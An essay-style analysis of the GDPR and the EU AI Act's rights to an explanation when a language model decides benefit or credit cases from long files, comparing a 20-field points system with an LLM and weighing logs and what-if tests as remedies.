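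Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, part of the law's preamble. A decision can still fall under this rule if a human signs it. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. If an official weighs the model's advice and makes the actual decision, the AI Act's right to an explanation may apply where the GDPR's doesn't.

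### Which duties already apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The instructions for use will become compulsory on 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The right to explanation in Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear how much an applicant can do with it before December 2027. High-risk systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly,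 except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, but have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They must document how they trained and tested a model, and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. This documentation describes the model in general, so it can't explain a particular benefit decision that an authority makes using the model.

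The GDPR already applies in full. The Commission's proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the postponement took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For now, the GDPR is the safest law for an applicant to rely on when facing a fully automated refusal.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much the GDPR entitles people to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

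The Austrian court's expert thought the company owed her the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the result.

The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't refuse to explain because the processing is complex, and trade secrets don't justify withholding all information. For the kind of profiling in this case, the Court suggested, it may be enough to tell people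 how far different data would have changed the result.

The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and easy to understand. A company that uses a simple points system can meet both requirements. If it instead uses a model that reads long files, the model will write an intelligible explanation, but the company would have trouble showing that the explanation describes the principles actually applied.

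### Assumptions behind the measures

Disclosure documents and rights to explanation work best under five conditions. The system takes a short, fixed list of inputs, and tests cover the range of cases it will handle. Each decision corresponds to one output, and people can name and rank the factors behind it. One document can describe the whole system.

A developer can specify every possible input to a form. A form with 20 yes-or-no fields can be filled in 1,048,576 ways, and a computer can score them all quickly. For a file, the developer can specify a page limit and the permitted formats, but not what the pages will contain. Images make a complete specification harder still, since the model may handle a scanned figure differently from a typed one. The Austrian expert's list would be of little use here, because the contents of a letter can't be divided into intervals that each receive a single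 value. The right to a copy of one's personal data still works, since the authority can hand over the data however long the file is.

Testing is less affected by these difficulties. If a developer draws 1,000 real files at random and finds 30 wrong decisions, the error rate on such files is probably between 2 and 4 per cent, however long they are. But an applicant can't learn from this average whether her own file was decided wrongly. As earlier sections described, accuracy can change with the length of the input, the position of the evidence and the use of images, and few test files will have any particular combination of these. If only ten of the 1,000 files are over 250 pages and contain handwriting, and the model gets all ten right, its error rate on such files could still be as high as 26 per cent. Developers can help by reporting accuracy separately by length and format, which the duty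 to describe foreseeable circumstances arguably already requires.

A scoring model produces one number, whereas a language model may write a summary of each letter, then several pages of reasoning and finally a decision. If a summary leaves out a medical certificate, the decision may be wrong even if the final step is sensible. This problem arises because the model reads its own output, whether or not images are involved. The right to explanation covers the system's role in the whole procedure, so it doesn't depend on there being a single output. It is less clear how the 2023 ruling on credit scores applies when an official draws strongly on a summary instead of a number.

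When a decision is based on a form, the factors are easy to list because the fields already have names. When it is based on a file of text and images, the list depends on how an investigator divides the input, and a passage and an image may affect the decision only in combination.

This assumption can fail for forms too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a bank balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, which assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 won't count against her. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false even if the advice was correct when she received it.

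Their remedy is an explanation card, which states how far the advice holds. In one example, a model tells an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 German marks. The card adds that the advice stays valid if she saves more, but only as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. The researchers derive such statements by finding a region around the suggested values in which the decision stays the same. If l and u are the lower and upper limits for every field and t is the score needed for approval, then

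f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Günther and colleagues developed the cards for data in tables. The texts of letters have no natural order, so no one can say which letters lie "between" two others. A bank could test many variants of a letter, but it couldn't guarantee the result for variants it hadn't tested.

When a system takes long inputs or images, a model card can't describe all of it, because much of what determines a decision lies outside the model. The authority's standing instructions, the examples it puts in the context and the number of tokens it allots to each scan can all change the result. The developer can't document settings that its customers choose, but the authority can record them, so the problem isn't hard to fix. The authority would need to update the record whenever it changed its instructions or the developer changed the model.

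Some duties don't depend on these assumptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover duties that have applied since 2 August 2026, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. An authority can always name the developer, state the system's purpose, and let a person contest a decision before a human official.

### The same benefit refused by two systems

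In a simple example, a city uses a scoring model with 20 fields to decide who gets a benefit for people in financial hardship, for which the law leaves some room for judgement. The city approves applications that reach 60 points. One applicant has 74 points before the deduction for income, which is one point for every 20 euros of monthly income above 1,500 euros. Her income is 1,900 euros, so she loses 20 points, ends up with 54, and is refused the benefit.

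In the neighbouring county, a language model reads the applicant's whole 300-page file, including scanned letters, and decides whether she is in hardship. It also refuses her, and writes that her income is too high. The table shows what the city and the county could truthfully tell her.

| Her question | The city's answer | The county's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system read? | These 20 values | This file and these instructions |
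| Why did it refuse? | You had 54 points and needed 60; your income cost you 20 | The model wrote that your income was too high, which may not be its only reason |
| What would have changed the result? | An income of 1,780 euros or less, with everything else the same | With an income of 1,700 euros throughout the file, it approved in 17 of 20 runs |
| Did my postcode matter? | It isn't one of the fields | We changed it and saw no effect in 20 runs |

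The city can calculate its answers from the formula, and anyone with the formula can check them. Górski points out that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender, so another field might have the same effect as the postcode, but the applicant knows which 20 fields to question.

The county must run experiments to answer the last two questions. To lower the income, it must edit the payslips, the tax form and the bank statements together, or the model could still read the old figure in one of them. To change the postcode, it must also edit the letterheads on the scans. Even if the model refuses the edited file in all 20 runs, that doesn't rule out an effect from the edit, since a model with a 14 per cent chance of approving the file on each run would still refuse it 20 times in a row in about one test in 20.

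The county also can't truthfully rank its reasons or say that nothing else in the file mattered. Saying that the model "considered all your documents" would be misleading, because the model can receive a document without using it.

### Whether usable reasons are enough

One reply is that the law requires reasons people can use, not a description of attention heads. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), available on the Austrian social ministry's website, similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

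Górski builds on this to argue for what he calls justifiable AI. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what justifies it. A technical explanation describes how the system reached its conclusion. A 55-year-old might learn from it that her age contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal, but not whether the refusal was lawful. A justification connects the decision to legal rules and the facts of her case. He warns that technical explanations alone can become a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally and customers learn nothing useful.

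An applicant doesn't need a complete account of the model's computation. A county official could read the file and write a proper justification for the refusal, whatever the model did. If the law set an income limit and the applicant was clearly over it, that justification would contain most of what she needs to know.

But causes also matter legally. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant information about a consumer's finances. If a postcode tipped the decision, the lender may have broken this rule even though the applicant's income would have justified a refusal, and a justification written afterwards could conceal this. The Court of Justice also asked for the principles "actually applied", which a sound justification for the same result needn't contain. Górski himself wants a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation. His argument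 reduces how much the county must find out about the model, but the county still has to establish whether a few important factors affected the decision.

### The comparison with human decisions

Human officials can't describe what their neurons did either. An official who distrusts people from a certain district may sincerely cite an applicant's income as the reason for a decision, and a tired one reading a 300-page file may miss a letter in it. We accept officials' decisions if they give adequate reasons and people can appeal. It would be inconsistent to reject a model only because its stated reasons may be incomplete.

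This is a good argument against demanding a full explanation from models, but a weaker one for treating a model's stated reasons like an official's. Appeal procedures reflect long experience of how officials go wrong. A model may change its answer when two irrelevant annexes swap places, and a reviewer would be unlikely to check for that. A model's prejudice can also affect more people. An official who decides 500 cases a year can apply a prejudice to at most 500 applicants in that time, while a model that handles all of the county's 50,000 cases can apply it to everyone.

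On the other hand, models are easier to test than people. The county can give its model the same file 1,000 times, changing only the postcode, and the earlier runs won't affect the later ones. Nobody can test an official this way. This supports holding models to a higher standard of testing than officials, because that standard is achievable.

### Logs and what-if tests

The most practical proposal is to keep good records and test contested decisions. The Court's suggestion about different data supports this, since a what-if test shows directly whether a change would have altered the result. The county would have to store the file as the model received it, the instructions, the settings, the model's version and its full output. It would also need continued access to that version, which it can't guarantee if the developer runs the model, because the developer could withdraw it.

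The tests are practical for the small share of applications that people contest, but running them on every application would take a lot of computation. At 400 words a page, a 300-page file has 120,000 words, or 150,000 to 200,000 tokens by Google's ratio. Testing ten changes with 20 runs each would take 30 to 40 million tokens.

The usefulness of a what-if result depends on which changes are tested, and the applicant may not know what to ask about. The county could let her propose some changes and always test a standard set, including changes to her postcode, name and nationality. It could also follow the explanation cards in reporting how far each result held, by trying incomes of 1,600 and 1,500 euros as well as 1,700.

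Tests and logs can give the applicant something close to what the Court described if the county reports which changes it tried and doesn't present the results as a complete explanation. Logs alone aren't enough, because they record the model's written reasoning, which may omit a cause.

### Keeping high-stakes decisions simple

An authority could avoid much of the problem by not letting a language model decide. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple algorithms that their staff can work with easily. The county could use its model to read the file and fill in the city's 20 fields, and leave the decision to the points system. The applicant would then get answers as precise as the city's.

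The language model could still misread a payslip, and it might be that no one knows why. If it gets each field right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it fills in all 20 correctly for 82 per cent of files. But these mistakes are much easier to find than a hidden influence on a judgement. The county can send the applicant the 20 values, and if her income is wrong, she can see that and have it corrected without knowing how the model misread it.

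A form leaves things out, however. A letter explaining that the applicant's care costs will double next month may fit none of the 20 fields, although it bears directly on hardship. An official could decide such cases personally, but with 50,000 files a year, the county would probably use the language model to find the letters. An applicant whose letter it missed would again need an explanation of why the model missed it.
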